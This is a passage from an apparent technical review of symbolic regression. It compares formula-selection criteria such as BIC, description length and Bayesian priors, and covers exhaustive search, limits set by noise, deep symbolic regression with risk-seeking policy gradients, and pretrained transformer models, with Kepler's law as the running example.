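| a·√a | 13.9 | −74.5 | −32.9 |
| a·√a − 0.000305·a − 0.000069 | 0.1 | −75.2 | −21.2 |

PySR's score is the drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity, compared with the next simpler formula on the front:

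score = −(ln MSE₂ − ln MSE₁) / (C₂ − C₁).

Kepler's law has by far the highest score, because one extra node cuts the error about a millionfold. But PySR's default setting considers only formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front. Kepler's law has twice the error of the ten-node formula, so the default would return the ten-node formula.

The simplest formula on the front has no simpler one to be compared with, so the score can never select it. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) generated data that were just the number 31 plus random noise, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. PySR with default settings never returned a constant, and found a relationship between x and y every time. When the data came from a straight line, it found the line at low noise but returned heavily overfitted curves at high noise. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo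 are promoting a rival method, and a careful user could change PySR's settings, but the failure on a constant follows from how the score works.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for each fitted constant. For N data points and k constants, and leaving out terms that are the same for every formula, it is

BIC = N·ln(MSE) + k·ln N.

The ten-node formula's two constants add 2·ln 6 = 3.6 to its BIC, but halving the error lowers it by 4.2, so the formula ranks just ahead of Kepler's law. The BIC is an approximation for large datasets, and six points are very few. It also ignores a formula's form, which Bartlett and colleagues point out is a more basic flaw for this purpose. The six extra nodes add to the penalty only through the two constants among them.

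### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle also penalizes the complexity of a formula's form. It scores a formula by the length of a message that encodes the data as the formula followed by its errors. A longer formula takes more space but leaves smaller errors, which take less, and the best formula gives the shortest total message. The length is usually measured in nats, units of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

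The version of the description length that Bartlett and colleagues derived has three parts. The first covers the formula's errors and is minus the log of the likelihood, the probability of the data given the formula. In the table, this is (N/2)·ln(MSE), after leaving out a term that is the same for every formula. The second covers the formula's structure and is n·ln m for a tree with n nodes and m different symbols. The third adds ln(|θ|/Δ) + ln 2 for each constant θ, where Δ is the precision to which the constant is recorded and ln 2 accounts for its sign. The best precision is Δ = √(12/I), where I measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value. If the data determine a constant tightly, it has to be recorded more precisely, which makes the description longer.

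For the ten-node formula, the best precision for the multiplier of a is 0.00044. The multiplier itself is only 0.000305, so the method can't tell it from zero and removes it. The same thing happens to the other small constant, 0.000069. The formula now gives the same predictions as Kepler's law, but its form costs 10·ln 5 = 16.1 nats instead of 4·ln 3 = 4.4. Kepler's law wins by 11.7 nats. (The constant formula, 7.51, also loses its only constant, which is why its description length is so poor.)

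Of the rules tried here, only description length both compares all four formulas and clearly selects Kepler's law. But it depends on symbol counts, which change with the list of building blocks. Desmond notes that tan(x) has a shorter description than sin(x)/cos(x), so a formula's description is shorter if the user happens to supply the right function.

Many researchers still use their own judgement to choose a formula. Ferretti, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation*, ran PySR three times with different random seeds and searched the three fronts for formulas that predicted well and made physical sense. They preferred formulas whose structure appeared in more than one run, since such a structure is less likely to be an accident of the search. They then refitted the constants on the training and validation data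 together.

### Redundant forms

Counting nodes or constants measures complexity correctly only if each formula is in its shortest form. For example, (θ₁·a)·√(θ₂·a) has eight nodes and two constants, but only the product θ₁·√θ₂ affects its predictions. It therefore simplifies to θ·(a·√a), with six nodes and one constant. Without this simplification, the BIC would penalize the formula for a redundant constant. On a Pareto front, it would be placed at eight nodes instead of six, so a less accurate formula with six or seven nodes could wrongly appear on the front.

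Simplifying a formula with algebraic rules is hard because the formula may have to get longer first. In this example, the program has to split √(θ₂·a) into √θ₂·√a, which raises the count from eight nodes to nine, before it can merge the constants. A program that accepted only shortening steps would get stuck at eight nodes.

Equality-based simplification avoids this problem by keeping every form it finds, so a temporary increase in length does no harm. It applies all its rules, such as x + y = y + x, to a formula and stores the results with the original in an equality graph, which stores common branches only once to save memory. It repeats this until the rules produce nothing new or the graph reaches a size limit, then picks the shortest form in the graph.

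Rules of this kind find only forms that are exactly equal. Aldeia's method of matching branches by their values on the data can also remove parts that make almost no difference. In his tests, it produced simpler and more accurate formulas. But two branches with the same values on the data may differ elsewhere, and with only six planets it is easy to construct such a pair. Aldeia combined this method with constant fitting and a version of ε-lexicase selection that clusters formulas by error into a good group and a bad one. The resulting program was on the Pareto front for accuracy and simplicity in his comparison with other symbolic regression programs.

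### A prior taken from published equations

Forms with the same number of nodes and symbols have the same description length. For example, sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) score the same, though physicists often meet sums of sines and hardly ever a sine of a sine. A Bayesian method can express this kind of knowledge as a prior, a probability assigned to each formula before seeing the data.

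The Bayesian machine scientist, which Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes its prior from published equations. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) describes the source as 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. The prior probability of a formula is proportional to

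exp[−Σ(αₒ·nₒ + βₒ·nₒ²)],

where nₒ is the number of times operator o appears in it. Guimerà and colleagues chose the α and β for each operator so that formulas drawn from the prior would use it about as often as the published ones do, with a similar spread. The program then combines the prior with the data:

description length = BIC/2 − ln(prior).

A formula's probability given the data is proportional to e raised to minus its description length, so the formula with the shortest description is also the most probable.

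The program makes random changes to one formula by swapping an operator, adding a term or replacing a branch. It always accepts a change that shortens the description, and sometimes accepts one that lengthens it. Over a long run, it visits each formula in proportion to its probability. This produces a sample of plausible formulas, whose predictions the user can average instead of relying on a single formula.

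Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that this approach is consistent: with enough data, it picks the true formula with a probability approaching 1, provided that the prior doesn't rule it out. This is because the evidence from the data grows with every new point, while the prior stays the same. They concede that their prior is in a sense arbitrary, but say it is at least explicit, so others can criticise or replace it. With little data, the prior matters a great deal, and one built from famous equations will favour formulas that look like them. That may not suit a scientist looking for something new.

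The choice of prior can greatly change which formula is selected, as in research on cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion of the very early universe. Only three measured numbers constrain the formula for the energy that drove it. With the plain symbol count, the best formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the field behind the expansion. It fits, but Desmond thinks it unlikely that any sensible theory of particle physics would produce it. He and his colleagues then learned a prior from a catalogue of published inflation theories, recording which operators tend to appear together. With one list of building blocks, the best formula became θ₀·(θ₁ + (ln φ)²), which looks more like physics, though the prior had been built to prefer such formulas.

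### Scoring every formula

Every rule so far chooses among formulas that a search has already found. Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, a program by Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, instead generates every possible formula up to a set size from a given set of building blocks. Like the exhaustive search of Kronberger and colleagues, it merges duplicates and fits the constants of each distinct formula, but it ranks the results by description length. With eight building blocks and a limit of ten nodes, there were 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 distinct formulas. A complete run at this size takes about 200 processor-hours. Computing time rises so steeply with formula size that a much larger computer would raise the limit by at most about one node. The published version handles only one input variable.

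They tested several programs on 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. Their own program found the curve in a seven-node form, θ₁·θ₀^(x²), with constants matching 1/√e and 1/√(2π) to about eight decimal places. Operon found it in a redundant eleven-node form, while PySR and three other programs found only approximations. Desmond concludes that most symbolic regression programs fail even on very simple problems. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one dataset, although Kronberger and colleagues had similar results on the pipe and galaxy data.

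Bartlett and colleagues also applied it to 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. The standard model of cosmology gives the square of the expansion rate as θ₀ + θ₁·(1 + z)³, where z measures how much light has stretched on its way to us. Thirty-eight formulas had shorter descriptions. The best was θ₀·(1 + z)², which fits slightly worse but is cheaper to send:

| Formula | Misses | Form | Constants | Total (nats) |
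|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀·(1 + z)² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| θ₀ + θ₁·(1 + z)³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |

This result is not evidence against the standard model, because when the data are too few or too noisy, the method returns a formula that is too simple even if the true one is on its list. Bartlett and colleagues showed this by generating artificial measurements from the standard formula and running the same analysis. With errors of about 20%, as in the real data, the standard formula came first only with roughly 1,000 measurements. With errors of 5%, ten were enough.

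### When noise hides the formula

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked whether a better method could overcome this problem. They generated datasets of 25 to 400 points from two formulas, each with two inputs, and added different amounts of random noise. At each noise level, they made 40 datasets and ran the Bayesian machine scientist on each. If it found any formula with a shorter description than the true one, they counted the true formula as unlearnable from that dataset.

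For one of the formulas, with 100 data points, the true formula always had the shortest description when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 0.6, and almost never did when it was above 2. At still higher noise, the program suddenly began to return trivial formulas, such as a constant.

The threshold comes from comparing the true formula with a constant. A constant is cheap to describe, but it leaves all the variation in the data unexplained. As the noise grows, the variation that the true formula explains becomes a smaller share of the total, and eventually the saving no longer covers the formula's extra length. For 100 points or more, this happens at a noise level of about

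s = √( V·N / (2D + (k − 1)·ln N) ),

where V is the variance of the true formula's outputs, N is the number of points, k is the number of constants, and D is how many more nats the prior charges for the true formula than for a constant. Suppose V is 1, D is 10 and k is 3. The threshold is then 1.85 for 100 points and 3.54 for 400, so four times the data tolerate about twice the noise. A more complex formula, or one whose outputs vary less, becomes unlearnable sooner. The calculation gives an upper limit, because some other formula may overtake the true one before the constant does, but it was close to the threshold in the experiments.

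Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above the threshold no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. They reason that choosing the most probable formula is the best strategy on average, so if that fails, nothing else will do better. This holds when the prior matches the way the formulas arise. A scientist with a theory that rules out most of the alternatives has a different prior and therefore a higher threshold, which is one reason background knowledge helps so much when data are noisy.

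A program can miss the true formula and still predict well. When the noise is well above the threshold, it is so large that a constant predicts new points almost as well as the true formula. When the noise is well below the threshold, the program finds the true formula and predicts as well as the noise allows. A neural network trained on the same data stops improving once the noise is low, because it still has to interpolate between the points. Predictions are furthest from the best possible near the threshold, where several quite different formulas fit the data about equally well. According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, this seems to be usual with real data, so a single formula from a noisy dataset often has close competitors that the user never sees.

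## Deep symbolic regression: a neural network trained to write formulas

Deep symbolic regression trains a neural network to write formulas from scratch, shifting it towards the kinds that fit well. The network's weights store what it has learned, whereas a genetic program keeps only the formulas in its current population. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues developed the method at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described it in *Deep Symbolic Regression* (2019), and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. They used a large model to search a space of small ones. The network is a black box, but nobody has to interpret it, because the user keeps only the best formula.

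### Writing a formula one token at a time

The network writes a formula as a sequence of tokens, one for each node of the expression tree. The sequence starts at the top of the tree and covers each left branch before the right one, so a·√a becomes ×, a, √, a. The sequence needs no brackets because × always takes two inputs, √ takes one and a takes none. The × opens two empty places in the tree. The first a fills one, and the √ fills the other but opens a new place below itself. The last a fills that place, and the formula is complete because no empty places remain.

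At each step, the network assigns every token a probability, and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole formula is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The network is recurrent, meaning it works through a sequence step by step and carries an internal memory between steps. A recurrent network normally receives the previous token as its input, but that token can be far away in the tree. Suppose the program writes Kepler's law the other way round, as √a·a, or ×, √, a, a. When it chooses the last token, the previous one is the a under the square root, which belongs to a different branch. It is more useful to know that the empty place is the second input of a × whose first input is a √. Petersen and colleagues therefore feed in the parent (here ×) and the sibling (here √) of the place to be filled, with a blank if either is missing.

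The program can also rule out formulas while the network is writing them. Before each draw, it sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. Petersen and colleagues allowed only formulas of 4 to 30 tokens. They forbade operators whose inputs are all constants, since the result is another constant, and functions applied directly to their own inverse, such as log(exp(x)). They also banned trigonometric functions inside other trigonometric functions, arguing that almost no scientific field uses them. The standard formula for an FM radio signal, cos(ωt + β·sin(Ωt)), is an exception, so users should check that the rules suit their problem. *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (2023) extends this method to physical units, so that the network can't, for example, add a distance to a time. It reported better results than any other method on a benchmark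 of physics formulas.

Kepler's law has four tokens, so it is just long enough to be allowed. Suppose the available tokens are +, −, ×, ÷, √ and a, and an untrained network gives all permitted tokens the same probability. The chance of writing ×, a, √, a is then 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/6, or 1 in 900. The fives appear because a is forbidden at the first and third steps, where it would end the formula too early. The first 1,000 formulas would probably include the law, so the search would succeed before the network had learned anything. But a particular formula of 12 tokens would turn up only about once in two billion attempts if all six tokens were equally likely at every step.

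### The reward

The program scores each formula with a reward

R = 1/(1 + NRMSE),

where NRMSE is the square root of the NMSE. The reward is 1 for a perfect fit and approaches 0 for a terrible one. On the planetary data, Kepler's law earns 0.9998, the best straight line 0.89, and guessing the average period 0.5. A formula that is undefined at any data point earns 0. If the formula contains constants, the program first fits them with BFGS, starting each from 1, and then computes the reward.

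### The ordinary policy gradient

Training a neural network usually involves calculating how the error changes with each weight. That doesn't work here, because a small change in the weights alters the probability of writing a·√a but not how well a·√a fits the data. Petersen and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards.

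Let θ stand for the network's weights and p(τ|θ) for the probability that it writes the formula τ. The usual goal is to maximise the average reward,

J(θ) = Σ p(τ|θ)·R(τ),

where the sum runs over all formulas. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is Σ R(τ)·∇p(τ|θ). Because ∇p equals p·∇log p, this becomes

∇J = Σ p(τ|θ)·R(τ)·∇log p(τ|θ),

which is the average of R·∇log p over the formulas that the network writes. The program can therefore estimate it from a batch of them. Each formula in the batch pulls the weights in the direction that makes it more probable, and the reward sets the strength of the pull.

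Most programs also subtract a baseline, such as a running average of past rewards, from each reward. Formulas that score above the baseline then become more probable, and the others less so. The baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to zero.

### The risk-seeking policy gradient

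In symbolic regression, the user takes only the best formula out of perhaps two million. A network whose formulas mostly get a reward of 0.3, with a few getting 1, is therefore more useful than one whose formulas all get 0.8. Training for the highest average reward would favor the second network, which makes sense for a robot that has to perform well every time.

Petersen and colleagues therefore maximised the average reward of only the best fraction ε of the formulas. Let R_ε be the reward that separates this top fraction from the rest. If we treat the reward as a continuous quantity r with probability density p(r|θ), the new goal is

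J_risk = (1/ε) ∫ r·p dr,

where the integral runs from R_ε upwards. A change in θ alters the density and also moves the threshold, so the gradient has two terms:

∇J_risk = (1/ε) [ ∫ r·∇p dr − R_ε·p(R_ε)·∇R_ε ].

The second term looks hard to compute, because it contains the movement of the threshold. But the share of formulas above the threshold is always ε, so the gradient of that share is zero:

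∫ ∇p dr − p(R_ε)·∇R_ε = 0.

We can therefore replace p(R_ε)·∇R_ε with ∫ ∇p dr, which gives

∇J_risk = (1/ε) ∫ (r − R_ε)·∇p dr.

This is the average of (R − R_ε)·∇log p over the formulas in the top fraction. Unlike the ordinary gradient, it leaves out every formula below the threshold and requires the baseline to be the threshold itself. Petersen and colleagues adapted the proof from research on risk-averse learning, which maximises the average of the worst outcomes instead of the best.

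Here is a batch of ten formulas that a network might write for the planets. The ordinary update uses the batch's average reward, 0.42, as its baseline. With ε = 0.2, the threshold is 0.55, because eight of the ten rewards are at or below it.

| Formula | Reward | Weight in the ordinary update | Weight in the risk-seeking update |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·√(a + a) | 0.66 | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| a + √a | 0.60 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
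| √(a·a) | 0.55 | +0.13 | 0 |
| a − √a | 0.51 | +0.09 | 0 |
| √(a + a) | 0.49 | +0.07 | 0 |
| a/√a | 0.48 | +0.06 | 0 |
| √√√a | 0.46 | +0.04 | 0 |
| a·a + a | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0 |
| a·(a + a) | 0.14 | −0.28 | 0 |
| a·a·a | 0.03 | −0.39 | 0 |

Three of these formulas, the best and the two worst, start with ×. In the ordinary update their weights add up to 0.24 − 0.28 − 0.39 = −0.43, so the network becomes less likely to start a formula with ×. On average this is correct, since most products of a with itself overshoot badly. But Kepler's law starts with ×, and the best formula in the batch has the same first three tokens as the law (×, a, √). The risk-seeking update leaves out the two bad products and makes × more likely, so later batches will contain more formulas like a·√a.

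The network can settle too early on variations of the first good formula it finds. To counter this, the method adds a bonus for entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many different tokens. In the experiments, each batch had 1,000 formulas and ε was 0.05, so each update used 50 of them.

### Results on the Nguyen problems

Petersen and colleagues tested the method on the twelve Nguyen problems, a standard set of short formulas. Each problem came with 20 noise-free data points and the tokens +, −, ×, ÷, sin, cos, exp, log and the input variables. The researchers did 100 runs per problem, trying two million formulas in each run, and counted only symbolic recovery as a success. A later section covers the origin and weaknesses of the Nguyen problems.

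They compared it with Eureqa, with a basic genetic program from an open-source library, and with FindFormula, a function in Wolfram's commercial program Mathematica. They also trained their own network with the ordinary policy gradient and, separately, with priority queue training, which keeps the ten best formulas found so far and trains the network to reproduce them. The table gives the share of successful runs on three of the problems and on average.

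| Method | x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | √x | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking gradient | 100% | 35% | 96% | 83.6% |
| Priority queue | 93% | 41% | 21% | 75.2% |
| Eureqa | 70% | 85% | 0% | 73.9% |
| Genetic programming | 100% | 0% | 5% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary gradient | 1% | 3% | 5% | 46.7% |
| FindFormula | 100% | 0% | 71% | – |

FindFormula handles only one input variable. On the eight single-variable problems, it averaged 59%, against 88% for the risk-seeking method. The problem √x is harder than it looks because the tokens did not include a square root, so most programs had to build something like exp((x/(x + x))·log x). No method recovered x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y.

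The cleanest comparison is between three ways of training the same network. The ordinary gradient averaged 46.7%, the priority queue 75.2% and the risk-seeking gradient 83.6%. The last two both concentrate on the best formulas, so most of the gain came from that general idea and about 8 points from the risk-seeking gradient in particular. As the theory predicts, on √x the ordinary gradient finished with a higher average reward over the whole batch, while the risk-seeking gradient did better on the top 5% and on the single best formula.

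The researchers then removed the risk-seeking gradient, the entropy bonus and the constraints, alone and in combination. No single removal was disastrous, but some combinations sharply reduced recovery. The same constraints lowered the genetic program's success rate from 60.1% to 32.3%. A genetic program can check an offspring only after making it, and it replaces any offspring that breaks a rule with the parent, which makes the population less varied.

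On four harder variants of the problems, such as the cube root of x, the method recovered 59% of formulas, against 40.5% for the priority queue, 25% for FindFormula and 0.5% for Eureqa. On five variants with constants, such as sin(1.5x)·cos(0.5y), it succeeded in every run, while Eureqa succeeded in 48% of runs and genetic programming in 38%. It also found a formula for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n with an error below 0.000001%. The formula contained Euler's constant, 0.57721, which nobody had supplied.

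The method also stayed ahead of the others when Petersen and colleagues added noise of up to 10% of the target's typical size. In this test they counted a run as successful if the true formula appeared anywhere on the Pareto front. That measures whether the search found the formula, but a user with noisy data would still have to pick it out from the others on the front.

One reason to discount the lead over genetic programming is that the researchers compared the network with a textbook genetic program, much simpler than Operon. They did tune every method they could on two of the twelve test problems, trying 800 settings for the genetic program and 81 for each network. The genetic program was also faster when runs tested a fixed number of formulas, taking 23 minutes per run on one processor core against 32 for the network. When runs could stop as soon as they found the formula, the network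 took 8 minutes on average and the genetic program 15.

### Seeding genetic programming with the network's formulas

Genetic programming sometimes had the lower error on problems that the network rarely or never solved. On x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y, its average NRMSE was 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the network. Petersen and colleagues suggested that a genetic program can make small corrections to a formula it already has, whereas the network has to write a whole formula from scratch each time.

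Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding*, combined the neural network with genetic programming. The network writes a batch of formulas, which become the starting population of a genetic program. Running the genetic program for 10 to 25 generations worked best. The network then trains on its own formulas together with the best ones from the genetic program, the population is discarded, and the network writes a new batch. Each new population starts from better formulas than random trees would provide. The genetic program, in turn, finds formulas that the network would be unlikely to write.

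They tested this on 37 problems: the Nguyen set, three quotients of polynomials, and their own new set of 22, called Livermore, which they did not use for tuning.

| Method | Nguyen | Quotients | Livermore | All 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and genetic programming | 92.3% | 33.3% | 71.1% | 74.9% |
| Genetic programming with restarts | 88.7% | 2.7% | 58.2% | 63.6% |
| Network alone | 83.6% | 0% | 30.4% | 45.2% |

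The combination performed better than either method alone. In a separate test on the original Nguyen problems, it recovered 91.4%, while the 2021 method recovered 83.6%. It also beat an earlier hybrid from molecule design, which ran only one generation of genetic programming per training step and recovered 64.1% of the 37 problems.

In the other two rows, genetic programming alone beat the network alone by 18 points, reversing the first paper's result. This genetic program restarted repeatedly from new random formulas, used four kinds of mutation and obeyed the same constraints as the network. Much of the network's earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from comparing it with a weak genetic program. The 11-point gap between the first two rows is the fair measure of what the network adds. That gain depends on learning, since the combination recovered only 66% when the researchers froze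 the network's weights.

The risk-seeking gradient also no longer gave an advantage. The combination recovered 74.9% with priority queue training, 74.3% with the ordinary gradient and 74.0% with the risk-seeking one, differences within the margin of error. This is probably because the genetic program's formulas have already survived many rounds of selection, so even the ordinary gradient learns mainly from good ones. The derivation of both gradients assumes that the network wrote the formulas it learns from, which is no longer true here. In practice this did little harm, since training on the genetic program's formulas alone gave 74.8%.

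### Combining five strategies

Landajuela, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Deep Symbolic Regression*, built a larger system, uDSR, around the same network. It kept the genetic program and added three more strategies:

- It splits a problem with several inputs into smaller problems where it can, as a program called AI Feynman does.
- It can start from a network that has already trained on many artificial problems, an approach that the next section explains.
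- It has a new token, LINEAR, that stands for a whole polynomial.

LINEAR handles much of the constant fitting. Suppose the network writes √, LINEAR for the planets, meaning that T is the square root of some polynomial in a. The program squares the periods to undo the square root, then fits T² with the terms 1, a, a² and a³, using a form of least squares that favours few terms. If the periods were exact, the fit would give a³ a coefficient of 1 and the other terms 0, so two tokens would be enough for Kepler's law. The same two tokens would work with periods in days, but the coefficient of a³ would be 365.25².

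This works only if the program can undo every operation above LINEAR, so the token can't appear inside a sine. A formula can contain only one LINEAR and no other fitted constants. The program enforces these rules like the others, by giving tokens that would break them a probability of zero.

Landajuela and colleagues tested uDSR on SRBench, a public collection of 252 datasets. On the 130 problems with known formulas, uDSR beat all the earlier methods both at symbolic recovery and at reaching an R² above 0.999 on test data. On the 122 problems without known formulas, it was on the Pareto front for accuracy and simplicity, along with Operon, whose formulas were more accurate but longer, and the original 2021 method, whose formulas were simpler but less accurate.

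To find out what each part contributed, the researchers ran all 48 combinations on the known-formula problems, 62,400 runs in total. Genetic programming and LINEAR brought the largest gains with little extra computation, but they added a lot of complexity for the accuracy they gained. The researchers advised against them for users who want very short formulas. Splitting the problem also helped, though less when the other parts were already in place, and it multiplied the running time by roughly the number of smaller problems.

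Pretraining the network had mixed results. The full system did best with a network pretrained by reinforcement learning, but a network pretrained to reproduce known formulas worked badly with genetic programming. Pretrained networks wrote better formulas at first, but tended to be overconfident and explored less afterwards.

### Limits, and where the method stands in 2026

The basic method trains a new network from scratch for every dataset. The network is not given the distances and periods of the planets, only a single score for each formula it writes. After finding Kepler's law for the planets, the method would have to start over on the moons of Jupiter, which obey the same law with a different constant. Training the network in advance is an attempt to fix this.

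Constants take a lot of computing time because the program has to fit them separately for each formula, often a million times in a run. On the page for their software, *Deep Symbolic Optimization*, the developers warn that allowing free constants turns minutes into hours, and they recommend LINEAR for most uses. In the 2021 experiments with constants, Petersen and colleagues allowed at most three per formula and halved the number of formulas per run.

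The Nguyen problems also have only one or two inputs and, in the original set, no constants to fit. Success on them was a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. On the known-formula problems in SRBench, the 2021 method ranked fourth of 17 at symbolic recovery but fourteenth at accuracy.

In 2026, researchers still use the software and develop the idea. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026), for example, trains a network on a stored record of past attempts. But genetic programming remains a strong competitor. Kunjir and colleagues, whose formula for stretching DNA came from Operon, ran Deep Symbolic Optimization on the same data and got a maximum error of 0.15%, three times Operon's. Deep Symbolic Optimization's formula was also hard to interpret, because it multiplied an earlier researcher's approximation by the sine of an exponential of a hyperbolic tangent.

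The network came closer to the form of the exact formula on another of their problems, the factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n. The exact formula ends in an infinite chain of nested fractions. Kunjir and colleagues supplied the first three levels and asked both programs to approximate the rest. Operon's maximum error between n = 1 and n = 30 was about 250 times smaller than Deep Symbolic Optimization's. But all six runs of Deep Symbolic Optimization, which combined the network with genetic programming, produced the same expression, 22.101/(n + 1.2505/(n + 1.1432)). The exact chain continues 22.0755/(n + 1.0115/(n + …)), so the program had recovered the form of the next two levels. Its expression was more accurate than Operon's over 96% of the range, and at n = 100, far outside the training data, its error was about a tenth of Operon's.

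## Transformers trained in advance on synthetic equations

Deep symbolic regression trains a new network for every dataset. The alternative is to train one network in advance, usually a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models also use. A computer generates millions of random equations and calculates data from each, and the network learns to write down the equation from the data. The trained network can then write candidate formulas for a new dataset in seconds.

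*Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales* (Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach with a model called NeSymReS. A computer can generate as many training equations as it needs, with exact answers and very little computation, which is an advantage over training on text or photographs.

### How NeSymReS works

The equation generator uses Lample and Charton's method to draw random trees, and a computer algebra program simplifies them. Biggio and colleagues generated 10 million skeletons this way, each with up to three variables and three constants. A skeleton is a formula with each constant replaced by a placeholder, written here as C. The skeleton of 4.2·sin(0.3·x₁) + x₂ is C·sin(C·x₁) + x₂.

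To turn a skeleton into a training example, the program draws each constant at random between 1 and 5. It then picks a range for each variable between −10 and 10, samples points within it, and calculates the outputs. Each skeleton gets new constants and points every time it is used, so the network trained on about 225 million distinct equations. Training took three days on one graphics card.

The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the data into a set of vectors. It receives each number as 16 bits, because very large or very small values would make training unstable. The order of the points doesn't affect the formula, so the encoder updates each point's vector with an average over the others, using weights that depend on the points' values and not on their positions in the list. Comparing every point with every other would take a million comparisons for 1,000 points. NeSymReS instead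 compares each point with 50 vectors that it learns in training, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of points.

The second half, the decoder, writes the skeleton one token at a time, starting from the top of the tree, as in deep symbolic regression. But here the probability of each token depends on the encoded data as well as on the tokens so far. Training minimises

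−Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens, data),

which is small when the network gives a high probability to every token of the true skeleton.

On a new dataset, the program uses beam search, keeping the 32 most probable partial skeletons at each step. BFGS then fits the constants of each finished skeleton from four starting points, and the program returns the formula with the smallest error after adding a tiny penalty for length. For the planets with periods in days, one correct skeleton is C·a·√a, and only C, about 365, remains to be fitted.

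Biggio and colleagues tested NeSymReS on 52 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. On one processor, it matched the best accuracy of a basic genetic program more than a thousand times faster, not counting training time. They counted a formula as a success if 95% of its predictions were within about 5% of the true values, a much looser standard than symbolic recovery. The skeletons of all 52 equations were among the 10 million used in training. The network still had to work out which skeleton matched the data, but the test didn't measure whether it could find an unfamiliar one. NeSymReS also did well on 200 equations held out of training, but these came from the same generator as the training equations.

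### Skeletons or complete formulas

NeSymReS leaves out the constants because, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) notes, a decoder with a limited vocabulary typically can't predict exact values. Kamienny and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to write the constants too. Their model is usually called E2E, for "end-to-end", and BFGS can refine its constants afterwards.

Otte, Franke and Hutter argue in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) that each design has a weakness. A skeleton contains no information about which constants are plausible, so the optimiser can settle on a poor value. A model that writes complete formulas can give the optimiser a good starting point, but transformers are bad at precise arithmetic, and one wrong digit can put the starting point far from the right value.

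Their own model, RASR, writes constants to three significant figures and uses them only as starting points. It writes −0.0421 as a minus sign, the digits 4, 2 and 1, and an exponent of −2. To test this choice, they also trained a version that wrote only skeletons and compared the two on twelve mostly real datasets. They measured "improvability", the percentage of a method's error that the best method on the same dataset would have avoided, so lower is better. The skeleton version scored 12.1% and the version with rough constants 9.5%.

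### Outside the training distribution

The network minimizes its training loss by giving each skeleton a probability equal to the share of matching training datasets that came from that skeleton. The generator therefore acts as a prior, like the one the Bayesian machine scientist takes from published equations. Biggio and colleagues regard this as a strength, because users can train a model on the kinds of equations they expect. But the network learns nothing about equations and data that the generator never produces.

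NeSymReS accepts at most three variables, and RASR at most eleven. If a dataset has more than eleven, RASR keeps those that correlate best with the target. It also uses at most 2,048 rows. Four of the twelve datasets exceeded RASR's limits. Its improvability was 7.4% on all twelve datasets and about 4% on the eight within these limits.

Input ranges also cause trouble. NeSymReS was trained on points between −10 and 10. The six planets' distances fall within this range, but Uranus's, at 19.2, does not. A user could divide all the distances by 10, which in Kepler's law changes only the constant. Rescaling can't fix every mismatch between the training inputs and the data. Flash-ANSR, another pretrained model from 2026, was trained on inputs drawn evenly and independently, much like those in the Feynman problems. On these problems, without noise, its formulas had an R² above 0.999 in 89.5% of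 runs, against 78.9% for RASR. On a set of problems from differential equations, with 10% noise, Flash-ANSR reached this level in 41.4% of runs and RASR in 65.0%.

The decoder can only output tokens from its vocabulary, which limits the operators a formula can contain. NeSymReS couldn't produce x⁶ or xʸ, so it couldn't solve three of the twelve Nguyen problems.

Otte and colleagues argue that earlier pretrained models did badly on real data because their training data were too clean. They generated inputs from random networks of cause and effect, so that the columns were correlated as in real tables, and added irrelevant columns and noise. A smaller model had an improvability of 18.3% when trained on older-style data and 9.5% when trained on the new data.

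RASR was then trained further by reinforcement learning, using the reward from deep symbolic regression. The model wrote 128 formulas for each of about 64,000 datasets. The reward measured how well a formula fit points that weren't used to fit its constants, minus a penalty for its size. The extra training lowered improvability from 10.0% to 7.4% and average size from 37.4 to 27.5 nodes. RASR had the best average accuracy rank on the twelve datasets, while the best earlier pretrained models came 18th and 19th of 28. Twelve datasets is a small sample, and RASR used a graphics card while most of its rivals ran on one processor core. But comparisons between versions of the same model support the claim that the training data were a large part of the problem.

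### Planning with Monte Carlo tree search

A decoder chooses each token before anyone knows how well the finished formula will fit. Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead by trying out ways to finish the formula. Each node of its search tree is a partial formula, and each branch adds a token. The search repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the empty formula, it follows the most promising branches down the tree.
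2. At a partial formula with untried tokens, it adds a new branch.
3. It completes the formula, often at random, fits any constants, and computes a reward.
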